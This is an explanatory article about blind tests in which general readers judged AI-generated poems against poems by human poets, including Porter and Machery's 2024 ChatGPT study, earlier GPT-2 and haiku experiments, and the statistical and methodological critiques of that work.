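# Blind tests in which general audiences prefer AI-generated poems and pictures to human work

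## How blind tests of AI poems and pictures work, and what they found before 2023

In a blind test of art, people judge a work without knowing who or what made it. Since 2023, several such tests have used poems and pictures from generative AI, programs that produce text or images on request. In some of them, general audiences rated the AI work above work by famous poets and painters, and often guessed its origin wrongly. In most earlier tests of poetry, readers preferred the human poems, sometimes without being able to tell which ones those were.

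A general audience is made up of people with no training or professional practice in the art they judge. Experts have at least one of these, though researchers define expertise differently. The famous poets and painters in these tests are canonical artists, meaning that critics, anthologies and museums have long treated their work as important.

### Guessing the maker and choosing the better work

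In blind tests, people do an origin task, a preference task, or both. In an origin task, they guess whether a human or an AI made the work. In a preference task, they rate works or choose the one they like better.

Whether people can tell AI work from human work is a separate question from which they prefer. Most people can tell a violin from a trumpet with their eyes shut, but that doesn't show which they would rather hear. People can also prefer work from one source without being able to identify it. A reader may keep choosing poems from the same source without suspecting it, because the poems share something, such as regular rhyme, that the reader enjoys but doesn't connect with machines or people. So even if nobody can tell AI poetry from human poetry, people may still like one better.

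When the same people both rate poems and guess which ones a machine wrote, the task they do first can also affect the second. People who guess first may rate a poem lower because they think a machine wrote it, while people who rate first may guess that a machine wrote the poems they rated low.

### Reading the numbers

On a rating scale, people score each work separately. If readers give one poem an average of 5 out of 7 and another an average of 4, the gap is one point. In a forced choice, people see two works and must pick one. If the human poem wins 57 of 100 pairs, its win share is 57%. Readers who dislike both works can show it with low ratings but not in a forced choice, so a poem can win 57% of its pairs even if readers dislike it.

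Chance level is the score expected from guessing, which is 50% when there are two possible answers. In *Creating a digital poet* (2026), fifty readers, all humanities students or graduates, each saw three poems by established poets and three by a language model, without being told how many were by each. They labelled the human poems "human" 81 times out of 150 (54%) and the model's poems "human" 78 times out of 150 (52%). Both figures are needed because a reader who always answered "human" would be right about every human poem and wrong about every one of the model's. The 95% confidence intervals, which show how far luck could plausibly shift such figures, run from 45.7% to 62.2% for the human poems and from 43.7% to 60.2% for the model's. Both include 50%, so the result is consistent with guessing. It is also consistent with a slight real ability, say 55% correct, that a test this small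 could not reveal.

If a large group scores well below chance, such as 40% right when guessing would give 50%, its members are noticing a real difference between the AI and human work but mislabeling which is which.

An odds ratio is the odds of an outcome in one group divided by the odds in another, and 1 means no difference. For those fifty readers, the odds of the answer "human" were 81 to 69 (1.17) for human poems and 78 to 72 (1.08) for the model's. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of about 1.08. An odds ratio differs from a ratio of percentages, and the difference grows as the percentages move away from zero.

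Cohen's d is the difference between two averages, measured in standard deviations (the usual spread of scores around their average). If AI poems average 4.5 and human poems 4, with a standard deviation of 1, then d is 0.5. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Even with a medium effect, the two sets of scores overlap a lot. If the scores follow a bell curve and d is 0.5, a random score from the group with the higher average will be higher than a random score from the other group about 64% of the time.

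### Who picks the poems

A language model can produce a dozen poems in seconds, and a person can then choose one for the test. Researchers call this "human in the loop". With a "human out of the loop", the output goes into the test as the model generated it, with no selection. A test of selected output measures both the model and the taste of the person who chose.

The human work is selected too, though less visibly. Editors, critics and anthologists have already picked out a canonical poet's poem before any experimenter finds it. Comparing that poem with a model's unselected output gives the human side an advantage, so a win for the model is more surprising and a loss is less informative.

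### The poetry results up to 2022

Readers had trouble telling machine-written poems from human ones even before large language models. Marklová, Vinš and colleagues (2025) review the early work in *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* In a 2015 trial by Oscar Schwartz with rule-based programs, about 65% of readers could not identify the maker, though the trial lacked experimental control. Hopkins and Kiela used a small neural network in 2017, and readers misattributed 48.6% of the human poems and 53.8% of the machine's. In 2018 Lau and colleagues tested Deepspeare, a verse-writing system, and found that people distinguished its poems from human ones with 53% accuracy. Deepspeare's poems did better than the human poems on rhyme and metre but worse on emotion and readability.

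GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, was a general text model not designed specifically for poetry. Köbis and Mossink (2020) used it in two experiments, reported in *Artificial Intelligence versus Maya Angelou*. They paid participants for correct answers so that failure to tell whether a person or the AI wrote a poem could not be blamed on lack of effort.

In the first experiment, 30 amateurs recruited online each continued a poem from two given lines, and the researchers randomly selected 20 of their poems. GPT-2, after extra training on poets such as Robert Frost and William Blake, continued the same two lines, and the researchers chose which of its poems to use. Then 192 judges each read ten pairs of poems and picked the one they liked better in each pair. If a judge picked the human poem, its writer could win €2. If the judge picked GPT-2's poem, the money went to a randomly chosen person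 instead, so judges had no charitable reason to favour the human.

Judges preferred the human poems in 56.97% of 1,915 comparisons. Half of the judges knew which poem was which, and this made no significant difference. Those who did not know chose the human poem 5.59 times out of ten on average, still reliably more than half. The same judges then tried to name the human poem in each pair, for €0.50 per right answer, and were right 50.21% of the time, about what guessing would achieve.

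For the second experiment, Köbis and Mossink replaced the amateurs with professional poets, including Maya Angelou and Hermann Hesse, and gave the first two lines of each poem to the largest version of GPT-2. This time, some judges saw the GPT-2 poem that the two researchers had agreed was best, while others saw one drawn at random from the same batch. Across 384 judges, the human poems won 64.90% of comparisons. They won 66.9% against randomly chosen GPT-2 poems and 62.3% against the selected ones, so selection helped GPT-2 a little but left most of the gap.

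Selection mattered more for the origin task, which a separate group of 185 people did. They averaged 6.55 correct rounds out of ten with unselected poems and 5.37 with selected ones (Cohen's d = 0.62). The score for selected poems did not differ significantly from chance, and the paper's subtitle, that people "cannot differentiate" the two kinds of poetry, rests on this result. The support is weak, because with 96 readers a score of 5.37 falls just short of significance, and Köbis and Mossink's own Bayesian analysis found only weak evidence that these readers could not tell the poems apart. Readers who could name the poets were also better at the task, so some of the correct answers probably came from memory.

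The preference task was only partly blind. In the amateur experiment, even the uninformed judges knew that every pair held one human and one AI poem, so they could have favoured whichever they thought was human. Because guesses about origin were no better than chance, this bias would not have consistently favoured either side, and the small preference for the amateurs' poems looks real. When unselected AI poems were compared with professionals' poems, people could tell the origin about two times in three, so bias and taste are harder to separate.

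*The Pure Poet* (Gunser, Gottschling and colleagues, 2022) tested German texts produced through a more collaborative use of AI. It used the openings of 18 poems and short prose texts by Franz Kafka, Friedrich Hölderlin, Robert Gernhardt and Paul Celan. People with a professional background in literature continued each opening twice, once alone and once with a writing tool based on GPT-2. They could edit at most 25% of the words in the AI versions, so these were selected output with some human corrections. In one study, 120 readers compared the AI versions with the continuations the professionals wrote alone. In another, 302 readers compared the same AI versions with the original authors' continuations.

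Readers did somewhat better than chance at telling human texts from AI texts. They recognised 59.72% of the professionals' continuations and 66.48% of the canonical authors' as human, and identified the AI texts correctly 57.96% and 59.78% of the time. Gunser and colleagues suggest that Hölderlin's eighteenth-century German and elevated style, and Gernhardt's punchlines, made the originals recognisable.

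The ratings favoured the human texts on all five qualities in both studies. The table gives the size of that advantage in Cohen's d.

| Quality | Literature professionals over AI | Canonical authors over AI |
|---|---|---|
| Well-written | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| Inspiring | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| Fascinating | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| Interesting | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Aesthetic | 0.73 | 0.53 |

On every quality, the canonical authors' lead over the AI texts was smaller than the living professionals' lead, although readers more easily recognised the canonical texts as human. The comparison is rough because different people took part in the two studies. Köbis and Mossink's results also point the other way, since professional poets beat GPT-2 by more than amateurs did, though the version of GPT-2 also differed. Still, the comparison is an early sign that canonical writing may appeal to general readers less than one would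 expect when the author's name is hidden.

A weakness of Gunser and colleagues' design is that readers rated each text only after deciding whether AI had helped to write it. Since they were right more often than wrong, any prejudice against supposed AI work would have lowered the AI texts' ratings. We can't tell from these data how much of the human texts' advantage comes from that.

Jimpei Hitsuwari and colleagues at Kyoto University ran an experiment with haiku, which the university described in *人間とAI のコラボレーションは、より創造的なアートにつながる* (2022) (roughly, "Human–AI collaboration leads to more creative art"). They took the human haiku from a *saijiki*, an almanac of season words with model poems, and the AI haiku from a system at Hokkaido University. Twenty of the AI haiku were chosen because three separate raters had scored them highly, and another twenty were drawn at random. The university's summary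 gives 20 human haiku, but Jiji Press' *AIとの共作、プロ上回る 俳句評価で実験* (2022) reported 80 poems in all, which would mean 40 human haiku.

The 385 participants, most of them laypeople, rated the selected AI haiku as the most beautiful. Jiji Press reports average scores of 4.56 for selected AI haiku, 4.15 for haiku by human poets and 4.14 for unselected AI haiku. Participants could not tell whether a person or an AI had written a haiku, and it made no difference whether they rated the haiku or guessed their origin first.

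Unselected machine haiku tied with published human ones, a much better result than GPT-2's, and the form probably helped. The Kyoto team chose haiku partly because such a short poem leaves the reader to fill in the image, so an AI haiku may score well if the reader can complete it. GPT-2's poems had to make sense and keep a consistent tone over eight lines or more, which left more room for mistakes.

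The win for the selected AI haiku should be interpreted with care. The three people who picked them were amateurs, like most of the several hundred people who then rated them, which the Kyoto researchers list among the study's limits. The AI haiku had therefore already been screened for lay taste. No panel of laypeople had screened the human haiku, which were presumably chosen by editors. A fairer test would have had the same three people pick the best human haiku too.

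Participants also gave lower ratings to the haiku they thought were written by AI. In Kyoto University's *Basho in the machine* (2022), Yoshiyuki Ueda, one of the researchers, interprets this as algorithm aversion, an unconscious bias against work that people suspect a machine made. The same pattern would appear if participants disliked a haiku and then guessed that AI had written it, so the correlation alone can't show which explanation is right.

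Up to this point, machine poems had beaten human ones overall only in a very short form and when people helped select them. Around 2023 and 2024, preferences reversed in some studies. Marklová and colleagues describe a 2024 test in which non-experts rated poems by GPT-3.5, a later OpenAI model, above human poems for beauty and rhythm, and identified the maker correctly slightly less often than chance. Better models would be enough to explain why AI poems pass as human, but not obviously why readers prefer them, since a perfect imitation should only be rated as highly as human work.

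## Ten famous poets against ChatGPT: the 2024 study by Porter and Machery

In two widely reported experiments, Brian Porter and Edouard Machery of the University of Pittsburgh compared poems by ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, with poems by Shakespeare, Dickinson, Eliot and seven other poets. They published the results in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably* (2024). They did not select ChatGPT's best attempts, but general readers still rated its poems higher. Readers did slightly worse than chance at guessing whether a human or ChatGPT had written a poem.

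Porter and Machery think the two results are connected. In their explanation, readers expected to like human poems more, so when they preferred the ChatGPT poems, they took this as a sign that a human had written them. The ChatGPT poems' higher ratings remain after a closer look at the data, though they come from only ten poems. Porter and Machery's explanation fits the data, but so do some others.

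### The poems and the readers

The study used fifty fairly short human-written poems, five by each of ten poets. The English poets were Chaucer, Shakespeare, Byron and the seventeenth-century satirist Samuel Butler. The other six were born in the United States: Dickinson, Whitman, Eliot, Plath, Ginsberg and Dorothea Lasky, the only one still living. According to Hedrih's *People cannot tell AI-generated from human-written poetry* (2025), Porter and Machery took the poems from an online database and avoided each poet's most popular works.

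Porter and Machery gave ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) the prompt "Write a short poem in the style of" followed by each poet's name. They kept the first five poems it produced for each poet, regardless of quality (Davis, 2024, *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*).

Avoiding the best-known poems made it harder for readers to answer from memory, as some of Köbis and Mossink's readers probably did. Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, recognised only two of the fifty human poems, both by Eliot. But the choice also reduced the human side's usual advantage in such tests, because the poems, though by famous poets, weren't the ones that generations of readers had singled out.

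The poet Jen Benka, a former head of the Academy of American Poets, objected to the database. In Literary Hub's *On the Report of Poetry's Death*, she noted that the site's owners do not guarantee that its content is free of errors. She also noted that Lasky does not appear on the site, although Porter and Machery name it as their only source. Benka does not point to a mistake in any of the poems, but her objections are a reason to check the texts.

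The readers were adults in the United States who signed up through Prolific, a service that pays people to take part in studies. The guessing experiment had 1,634 participants, and the rating experiment had another 696. In the guessing experiment, 90.4% read poetry a few times a year or less, 55.8% described themselves as not very familiar with it, and 66.8% were not familiar at all with the poet whose work they read.

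### Guessing the maker

In the guessing experiment, each reader saw ten poems in random order, five by one of the ten poets, chosen at random, and five imitations of that poet. The reader labelled each poem as human or AI, stated how confident they were, and could add an explanation. This produced 16,340 judgments, or about 163 for each of the hundred poems.

Readers were right 46.6% of the time. Because half the poems were human, that figure is enough to work out the size of the bias. Let *h* be the share of human poems that readers called human, and *a* the share of AI poems that they called human. Readers were right about a human poem with frequency *h* and about an AI poem with frequency 1 − *a*, so their accuracy was the average of the two:

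(*h* + 1 − *a*) / 2 = 0.466

Rearranging gives *a* − *h* = 1 − 2 × 0.466 = 0.068, so readers called the AI poems human about 7 percentage points more often than they did the human poems.

Porter and Machery describe this as AI poetry being "more human than human", a phrase that newspapers repeated. The effect is slight for a single reader, with an average of 4.66 right answers out of ten, where coin tosses would give 5. The word "indistinguishable" in their title isn't quite right either, because reversing every reader's answers would make 53.4% of them correct. Still, readers were mostly guessing. Porter and Machery remarked, in a passage that Literary Hub quotes, that readers "found the task very difficult, and were at least in part answering randomly".

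One of the AI poems should not have been in the test. Davis found that ChatGPT's first "Chaucer" poem is the opening of the *Canterbury Tales* with a few lines missing, so readers who called it human were wrongly marked as incorrect. But the poem accounts for only about 1% of the judgments. Even if every reader called it human, correcting the scoring would raise accuracy only to 47.6%, still below chance.

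Porter and Machery's statistics may overstate how certain the result is. Their test of whether accuracy differs from 50% gives a p-value below 0.0001, but it treats the 16,340 judgments as if each came from a different person reading a different poem. In fact, each reader judged ten poems, and each poem received about 163 judgments. If a few human poems happened to be baffling, hundreds of judgments would be wrong for the same reason, and the test would count each one as independent evidence.

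The five poems readers least often took for human were all by real poets. If authorship made no difference, the chance of all five being human would be about 3%. According to Smithsonian magazine's *ChatGPT or Shakespeare?*, the poem readers most often mistook for AI was Eliot's "The Boston Evening Transcript", a satire on the readers of a once-popular newspaper. So part of the bias probably comes from readers finding some human poems too odd to be human, not from ChatGPT's verse being especially lifelike.

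Despite these doubts, the guessing result has two strengths that the rating result lacks. It is based on a hundred poems, and each reader compared a poet's work with imitations of that poet.

Readers who reported more experience with poetry were not measurably better at telling the AI poems from the human ones. This is little evidence about experts, because only about 157 of the 1,634 participants read poetry more often than a few times a year, and even someone who reads a poem every week may have no training or professional practice.

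### Rating the poems

For the rating experiment, Porter and Machery used ten of the hundred poems, five by humans and five by AI. Readers scored each poem from 1 to 7 on overall quality and thirteen other qualities: how beautiful, inspiring, lyrical, meaningful, moving, original, profound and witty it was, how good its imagery, rhythm and sound were, and how well it conveyed a theme and a mood or emotion.

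All 696 readers saw the same mixture of poems, but the researchers randomly split them into three groups. The researchers told one group that each poem was by a named poet and another that each was by an AI program, regardless of who wrote it. They told the remaining 230 readers nothing about authorship. After rating each poem, these readers guessed whether a human or an AI had written it.

Across all three groups, readers rated the AI poems higher on overall quality, with a Cohen's d of 0.671. If the scores followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen rating of an AI poem would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of a human poem about 68% of the time. The gap was wider for rhythm, with a d of 0.847, but ratings for originality did not differ significantly.

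Readers who believed that all the poems were by an AI program rated their overall quality lower than readers who believed that all were by human poets (d = −0.508). According to the journal's press release, they gave lower ratings on 13 of the 14 qualities, regardless of who had really written the poems. Dolan (2026), in *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*, reports a later study of other kinds of writing in which people also judged the work more harshly if they believed that AI had produced it.

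This may not all be a penalty for AI, because the "human" label came with the name of a known poet. Readers may have raised their scores out of respect for Shakespeare, for example, as well as for human authorship. An experiment that credited the poems to unknown people could separate the two effects.

### Readers who were told nothing

The headline figure of 0.671 is not strictly a blind result, because it pools all three groups and about two thirds of those readers saw a label. The labels were the same for both kinds of poem, so they shouldn't favour either side.

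In *Beauty Is Human* (2026), Chen, Zhu and Zheng used Porter and Machery's published data to look at the 230 uninformed readers separately.

| 230 readers with no information about authors | ChatGPT poems | Human poets' poems |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer to "How good is this poem?" (1 to 7) | 5.30 | 4.18 |
| Share of judgments that the author was human | 61% | 55% |

The preference for AI poems is about as strong among uninformed readers as in the pooled data, so pooling did not create it. Uninformed readers rated the AI poems 1.12 points higher, with a standard error of 0.09 that accounts for each reader having rated ten poems. The label changed ratings by 0.81 points, which Porter and Machery give as 0.508 standard deviations (d), so one standard deviation is about 1.6 points. The 1.12-point gap is therefore a d of about 0.7, close to the pooled 0.671.

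The guesses also repeat the main finding of the larger experiment. These readers were right 47.3% of the time, again slightly below chance.

Andrew Dean, a literary scholar at Deakin University, suggested in a comment quoted by Smithsonian magazine that readers who prefer AI poems are expressing frustration with writing they find difficult. That is probably only part of the explanation. On average, readers rated the famous poets' poems near 4, the midpoint of the scale, and ChatGPT's poems well above it. Frustration with difficult poems is hard to accept as the whole reason for ChatGPT's high ratings.

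The ratings gap between the two sets of poems was also larger than the effect of the label. If the two effects add up, readers would have rated a ChatGPT poem labelled as AI about 0.3 points above a famous poet's poem labelled with the poet's name. This is an extrapolation, since a label may matter more for some poems than for others, but it suggests that prejudice against AI, though real, was weaker than the appeal of these particular poems.

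Even the uninformed readers had reason to suspect that some poems were AI-generated. The consent page described the study as one about perceptions of authorship in poetry, and after the first poem they knew that a question about AI would follow every rating. They could have marked down poems they suspected were AI-generated. This could have helped ChatGPT, because they suspected the human poems slightly more often.

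Mistaken beliefs about authorship would explain little of the 1.12-point gap in ratings. Readers rated poems they took for human 0.89 points higher than poems they took for AI, and they took ChatGPT's poems for human about 6 percentage points more often. Even if beliefs about the author caused the whole 0.89-point difference, mistaken beliefs would explain only about 0.05 points of the gap (6% of 0.89), and the rest has to come from the poems.

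### What ten poems can support

The rating experiment's greatest weakness is that it used only ten poems. Asking hundreds of people about them shows precisely how much people like those ten, but much less precisely how much they would like AI poems and human poems in general. In the same way, a thousand diners who eat at the same two restaurants can't tell you whether French food is better than Italian.

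Porter and Machery's main tests treat the 6,960 ratings for each quality as independent, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. They also ran mixed models, which account for some readers scoring everything generously and some poems doing well with everybody. In those models, the AI poems' advantage was significant for nine of the fourteen qualities and only suggestive for four more, meaning that the evidence favoured AI but didn't reach the researchers' threshold. This result is weaker than that of the main tests, but more believable.

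A simpler check doesn't depend on the number of readers. When the ten poems are ranked by rating, all five AI poems come above all five human ones. If authorship had nothing to do with the order, any five poems would be equally likely to take the top five places. There are 252 ways to choose five poems from ten, so the chance of the AI poems taking those places is 1 in 252, or about 0.4%. Counting the reverse result, with the human poems in the top five places, as equally surprising doubles that to 0.8%. Luck is therefore not a good explanation for the order of ten otherwise similar poems.

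The real poems and the imitations represented different poets, so the two sets differed in more than who wrote them. Porter and Machery used real poems by Chaucer, Shakespeare, Dickinson, Eliot and Lasky, and imitations of Butler, Byron, Whitman, Ginsberg and Plath, with one poem per poet. No reader compared a real poem with an imitation of the same poet.

The five poets on the human side are difficult for people who seldom read poetry. Chaucer wrote in Middle English, and four of the five Chaucer poems in the full collection were in the original language, with the fifth in modern translation. Shakespeare's English is four centuries old. Eliot baffled readers in the guessing experiment too. Poems by Byron, Whitman and Plath might have scored higher, and Davis thinks readers might have liked poets who wrote for a wider public, such as Longfellow, Kipling, Frost or Dorothy Parker, better.

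Swapping the poets would probably have made less difference to the AI poems because, according to Davis, ChatGPT's banal imitations have little of the poets' style. The comparison therefore depends heavily on the choice of human poems. It's good evidence that general readers prefer simple ChatGPT verse to less familiar poems by these five poets, but not yet that they prefer AI poetry to human poetry in general. A direct test would have readers rate each poet alongside imitations of the same poet, over many more poems.

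Benka raises a related worry in Literary Hub, that rhyme could have tilted the results towards ChatGPT because any reader can recognise it, unlike depth or meaning. This is more a guess about what the readers liked than a flaw in the experiment. ChatGPT's large advantage for rhythm fits that guess, since the rhythm of regular verse is obvious.

### Liking as a clue to the maker

Porter and Machery's explanation is that readers credit the AI poems to humans because they think those poems are better and believe that humans write better poems than AI does. The evidence is stronger for some steps in this explanation than for others.

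Porter and Machery suggest that people without the time or interest to reread a poem prefer one they can follow. ChatGPT's poems are clear about their subjects, while the real poems often need several readings. In ChatGPT's imitation of Plath, for example, the speaker describes a tangled mind, a weight on the chest and voices that never stop screaming, and is plainly unhappy. The ease of taking something in, which psychologists call processing fluency, can itself feel like pleasure.

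The best evidence for this step comes from the comments in the guessing experiment. Readers wrote some version of "doesn't make sense" in 144 explanations of human poems and only 29 explanations of AI poems, a ratio of about five to one. One reader complained in capital letters that Eliot's satire made no sense and could not have come from a being with feelings. Such remarks make up only about 3% of the 5,238 explanations, however.

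None of the fourteen scales in the rating experiment measured how easily readers understood a poem. The closest were about how well a poem conveyed a theme and a mood, and a poem can do both while remaining obscure line by line. So the experiment did not directly test the claim that clarity produced the higher ratings, though the claim is plausible.

Porter and Machery next suppose that readers expect human poetry to be better. Readers rated poems lower when told that AI wrote them, which supports this assumption. It doesn't prove that readers who aren't told who wrote a poem use the same expectation when guessing, since the people who guessed were not the people who saw the labels. Still, it would be strange if readers rated poems lower because of an AI label but had no opinion about whether humans or machines write better ones.

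The mistake follows from these two things. A reader who enjoys a poem thinks a machine couldn't have written anything so good and answers "human", while a reader who can't make sense of a poem thinks a program has strung words together and answers "AI". Both reason sensibly, but they start from a wrong idea of what AI poems are like.

Porter and Machery tested this by checking whether authorship still predicted readers' guesses after accounting for the readers' ratings. When they compared poems that readers had rated alike, the tendency to call AI poems human disappeared.

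Chen and colleagues found that among the uninformed readers, each extra point in a poem's quality rating went with an 11.5-percentage-point higher chance of the answer "human". This figure comes from comparing different readers' ratings of the same poem and allows for each reader's general habits, so the link isn't explained just by some poems being both likable and human-looking. The increase was nearly identical for AI poems (11.7 points) and human poems (11.4), and it was no smaller among readers who write poetry.

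We can use this slope to check whether liking is enough to explain the wrong guesses. Readers rated the AI poems 1.12 points higher, so liking alone would make them call the AI poems human about 13 percentage points more often (1.12 × 11.5). The actual difference was about 6 percentage points, so liking is more than enough, and something else seems to have reduced the difference.

Readers may have detected slight signs of machine authorship in ChatGPT's poems but had those signs outweighed by their enjoyment. The calculation behind this is rough, because a slope measured between readers of the same poem may not apply to differences between poems. This possibility is compatible with Porter and Machery's finding that the authorship effect disappeared, since a remaining difference of 7 points would be easy to miss with only ten poems.

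Some readers gave this reasoning themselves. Chen and colleagues searched the explanations from the guessing experiment for words of praise, such as "beautiful", "soul" and "meaningful", and for complaints, such as "generic" or "soulless". The answer was "human" for 90% of explanations with words of praise, 7% of those with complaints and 53% of all explanations. A word search misreads some comments. For example, a reader who thought a poem was human because AI has no emotions would count as complaining about the poem. The words of praise also appeared in only 8.5% of explanations, so this shows that some people judge this way, not that most do.

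### Other routes from poem to guess

As with the Kyoto haiku ratings, a link between liking a poem and thinking it human doesn't show which comes first. The uninformed readers wrote down their ratings before their guesses, but they could have decided by the second line that a poem was human and enjoyed it more for that reason.

The effect of the labels makes this a serious possibility. Telling readers that a human poet, rather than an AI program, had written a poem raised its rating by 0.81 points. Readers who weren't told who wrote the poems rated those they took for human 0.89 points above those they took for AI. The figures are close enough that belief could account for the entire link between rating and guess. Porter and Machery's check doesn't rule this out. If beliefs shape ratings, holding ratings constant also removes most of the differences in belief, so the authorship effect would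 vanish in that case too.

Readers' beliefs about authorship don't explain, however, why they liked the AI poems so much more, since mistaken beliefs account for only about 0.05 points of that gap. They also don't explain why readers thought people had written the AI poems in the first place, so something in the poems must have prompted that guess.

The Luddite, a blog critical of AI research, proposes that readers guess whether a poem is human simply by whether they understood it. On this view, people rushing through paid tasks prefer text that is easy to read and assume that machines are bad at producing it. The same quick impression determines both which poems they prefer and who they think wrote them, so they don't need to consult their enjoyment when guessing. The 144 complaints that human poems made no sense fit this account at least as well as they fit Porter and Machery's, because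 they concern comprehension rather than pleasure.

The Luddite goes further and argues that the results reflect working conditions on Prolific rather than taste. Its comparison with instant coffee is fair, since people in a hurry like convenient things. But it presents no evidence that these readers hurried, or that people with more time would have reversed the ranking. An experiment could test this by paying some readers to spend ten minutes with each poem. Until then, it is safest to describe the ratings as first impressions, which many people also go by when they read poems outside an experiment.

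Another possible explanation is that people like to give consistent answers. A reader who has just scored a poem 6 out of 7 may feel some pressure not to call it machine-made a moment later. Chen and colleagues say that the data do not rule this out.

They suggest an experiment that would help distinguish between these accounts. It is based on an old finding that people in a good mood rate their whole lives as more satisfying, but that the effect fades if somebody points out what caused the mood. If readers use their pleasure as evidence of a human author, then pointing out an irrelevant source of that pleasure should weaken the link between liking a poem and calling it human. If the belief comes first and the pleasure follows, the reminder should change little. The reminder would have to work without distracting readers or changing their ideas about the author, which is difficult to arrange,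 so the experiment would also need a comparison group that gets a different, equally distracting message.

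## What the preferred poems look like on the page

Porter and Machery think general readers liked the ChatGPT poems because they were easier to follow. Poems from a pilot study at La Trobe University in Australia help show what this means, because the human and machine ones begin with the same four lines, which makes them easy to compare.

### Two poems about a bee

Bishop, Santilli and colleagues gave the first stanzas of two Emily Dickinson poems to GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model than the one Porter and Machery used, and told it to finish each poem three times, closely imitating her tone and style. In one of the originals, the speaker wishes she could live like a meadow bee, going only where she likes and having no man visit her.

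The original and the GPT-4o version both mostly alternate four-beat and three-beat lines, as many hymns do, and rhyme mainly the shorter lines. GPT-4o's rhymes are exact ("glades" and "shades", "roof" and "proof"), while Dickinson's last stanza pairs "air" with "are". GPT-4o's last line, "My heart's true, quiet lease", is odd because no one in the poem has rented anything. GPT-4o seems to have used "lease" because it rhymes with "peace" and "cease".

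The images differ much more. GPT-4o's speaker soars over "verdant hills", finds sunlight in the trees and has the breeze for a friend, all images a reader would expect in a poem about nature. Dickinson's speaker flirts with buttercups, runs away with no police following, jumps over peninsulas and floats on "a raft of air".

The two poems also develop differently. In GPT-4o's version, which takes only one reading to understand, the speaker only wishes for freedom and imagines finding peace. Dickinson's speaker starts with the same wish, but it turns into a desperate escape from an unexplained "you". She then goes back to the bee, and the last two lines compare her idea of liberty to that of captives in dungeons. This ending makes the reader rethink the cheerful opening.

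In the pilot, eight students each read one of the two originals and its three GPT-4o versions, knowing that only one of the four was real. Seven of the eight confidently rejected Dickinson's poem as AI-written. They found it "stilted" and "jarring", and some distrusted her many dashes, which people now associate with chatbots. They called the GPT-4o versions "soothing", "serene" and "relatable", and some felt real emotion behind them. One student said that the poem they took for AI felt "like a computer in my heart", which may well have been a description of Dickinson's poem, since nearly everyone had picked the wrong one. When the researchers revealed the answer, students said they felt disappointed, alarmed and even betrayed.

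Eight students are too few to show how common this reaction is. With four poems to choose from, eight people guessing at random would average two right answers and would get one or none about 37% of the time, so the score is no evidence that students do worse than chance. The comments are more informative, but they come from one university and concern two poems by one poet. GPT-4o also had Dickinson's own stanza to build on.

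The three GPT-4o versions of the bee poem all told a similar, fluent story, so the original was the odd one out. That gave students who knew that only one poem was real a good reason to choose it, but almost none of them did.

### One form for almost every poet

In Porter and Machery's study, ChatGPT wrote fifty poems from prompts that gave only the poet's name. Davis read all fifty and found that they use very few of the techniques available to a poet. Of the 49 that don't copy Chaucer, 47 regularly alternate stressed and unstressed syllables, usually strictly. Five of the 49 are Shakespearean sonnets, two are single couplets, and the other 42 are in four-line stanzas. Nearly all the stanzas rhyme in pairs of lines (AABB) or on alternate lines (ABAB). The poems contain no literary or historical allusions, and their vocabulary tends to be much easier than that of the poets' own work.

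Only the Shakespeare imitations have the form of the poet's own work. In the others, Davis finds at most a loose likeness in mood: the Whitman poems are celebratory, the Plath poems pained and angry, and the Ginsberg poems rebellious. He compares them to the work of an untalented poet who has read a one-sentence summary of each author. That's a little harsh on the Dickinson poems, since three of the five alternate four-beat and three-beat lines, as she does in the bee poem. But the Dickinson poems also include the line "And felt the world amass", which Davis lists as nonsense.

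The mismatch is clearest with Whitman. Sawicki, Grześ and colleagues note in *Bits of Grass* (2023) that he did not use rhyme or four-line stanzas. All five of ChatGPT's poems in his style rhyme and are written in four-line stanzas.

Sawicki and colleagues had seen the same thing in a larger test. They asked three OpenAI models, including GPT-4, for 300 poems each in Whitman's style. Most were in rhymed four-line stanzas, often even after the researchers asked the models to stop using them. A classifier (a program trained to sort texts into groups) then separated each model's poems from real Whitman with no errors in 200 cases.

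GPT-4 could reproduce five of ten Whitman poems almost word for word, but asking ChatGPT for his style wasn't enough to get a close imitation. An older model that the researchers had trained further on his poetry imitated him far better, and the classifier could tell its poems from Whitman's with only 61.5% accuracy, not far above chance.

### Are the poems "indistinguishable"?

ChatGPT's poems are so uniform that Davis can distinguish them from the human poems with a rule based only on form. A poem counts as ChatGPT's if it is a Shakespearean sonnet or a single couplet, or if it uses four-line stanzas rhymed AABB or ABAB. The rule correctly classifies 87.8% of the ChatGPT poems and 88% of the human ones, while Porter and Machery's readers did slightly worse than chance. Five of the six human poems it misclassifies are sonnets by Shakespeare.

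Davis made the rule after looking at the poems, so it probably fits this set better than it would fit a new one. He also tried it on an anthology of 702 human poems and it classified about 85% of them correctly, but that doesn't test how well it identifies AI poems. It would miss GPT-4o's bee poem, for instance, which takes its rhyme pattern from Dickinson.

Porter and Machery's title is wrong if "indistinguishable" describes the poems, but it's more defensible if the word describes what these readers could do. In the set of ten Whitman poems, all five by ChatGPT fit Davis's rule and none of the real ones do, so almost anyone could sort them into two piles. Readers would still have to know which pile was Whitman's, and someone who thinks of poetry as rhyming verse could easily pick the wrong one. If half the readers labelled the piles correctly and half the wrong way round, their average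 score would be 50%, even though they had all seen the difference.

Many readers probably didn't sort the poems that carefully, and some were just guessing. But the example shows why a score near chance doesn't mean two kinds of poem look alike. *What genre of writing is AI-generated poetry?* (2024), a blog post, reports that its writer took a quiz made from the study's poems and got every answer right "with little effort". Davis expects most readers would do very well if they first saw five labelled examples of each kind, though he doubts the experiment would be worth running.

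### Problems with the materials

Porter and Machery avoided the poets' best-known work, but ChatGPT quoted some of it, so readers who thought those poems were human-written were at least partly right. Besides the poem that copies the *Canterbury Tales*, Davis found a "Dickinson" poem that opens with the whole first stanza of her "'Hope' is the thing with feathers", minus the dashes. A "Byron" poem begins with his famous line "She walks in beauty, like the night".

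Even so, three such poems out of fifty are too few to lift the readers' accuracy above chance.

The Chaucer comparison was unusual because most of the real poems were in Middle English, while ChatGPT's imitations were in modern English, apart from one stanza with old spellings. The language was an easy clue for readers who knew when Chaucer lived, but others may have found the real poems unintelligible.

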